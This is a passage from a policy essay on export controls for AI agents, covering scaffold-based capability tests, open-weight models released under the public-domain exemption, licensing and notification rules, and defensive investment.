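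A test that needs fewer resources might be enough if the base model largely determines what an agent can do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the best-known demonstrations of powerful scaffolds used models at or near the frontier, and METR found that its simple scaffolds did about as well as commercial ones. But Goemans and colleagues argue that better scaffolds let more people reach a dangerous level of capability even if the maximum stays the same. This argument is strong for a fixed threshold, because a model just below the threshold needs only a small improvement to cross it.

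A government could instead apply controls when the buyer adds the tools. The November chip rule does something similar. If a data centre abroad starts providing too much computing power to a restricted customer, the new use can require a licence even though the original export did not. But data centres are easier to monitor because they are large and their operators have customer records. A foreign official would not see a buyer connect downloaded weights to a scaffold on a private server, so the rule would mainly burden companies honest enough to report what they had added.

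Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers follow public leaderboards and code-sharing sites after release, and retest their models when somebody finds a better scaffold. The developer of a hosted model can then tighten access, but if a buyer already has the weights, an official can only block the next sale.

### Models that anyone can download

Even if an action test covered the open agent, the public-domain exemption would usually exclude it from control. China's draft export controls have the same gap. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai became available for download in the same month that Beijing proposed restricting AI tools that find software flaws.

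There are good reasons for the exemption. Requiring a licence for something an adversary can download achieves nothing, and open models have many legitimate users. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 cited start-ups, researchers, and organisations whose data is too sensitive to send to a closed provider, and let developers choose between open and closed release. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that strict rules on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

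A government that wanted to control such models could require a licence before publication. US law already does this for code that is ready to make a gun on a 3D printer or machine tool, which since 2020 has stayed under export control even if it is posted online. Applying the same rule to AI weights would delay everyone, including researchers and companies. It would probably also face a free-speech challenge, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, although whether weights count as speech is unsettled. And the rule would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, so American users might switch to Chinese models.

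Notification would be much less burdensome. People who publish certain unusual encryption code in the United States must email its web address to the Bureau and to a coordinator at the National Security Agency, after which the code is free of export controls. An AI version could require developers to send officials the model and its test results a month before release. This would give software companies time to repair the flaws the model could find, but it would not restrict who could get the model after release.

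The remaining option is to accept that such models will spread and spend money on defence. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities become common, including wide use of frontier models for defence. Much of the cost would fall on hospitals, water companies and taxpayers instead of developers. This approach would also conflict with a strict action test, because a foreign hospital might have to wait for a licence to buy an agent that could protect it from attackers using a model they downloaded for free.
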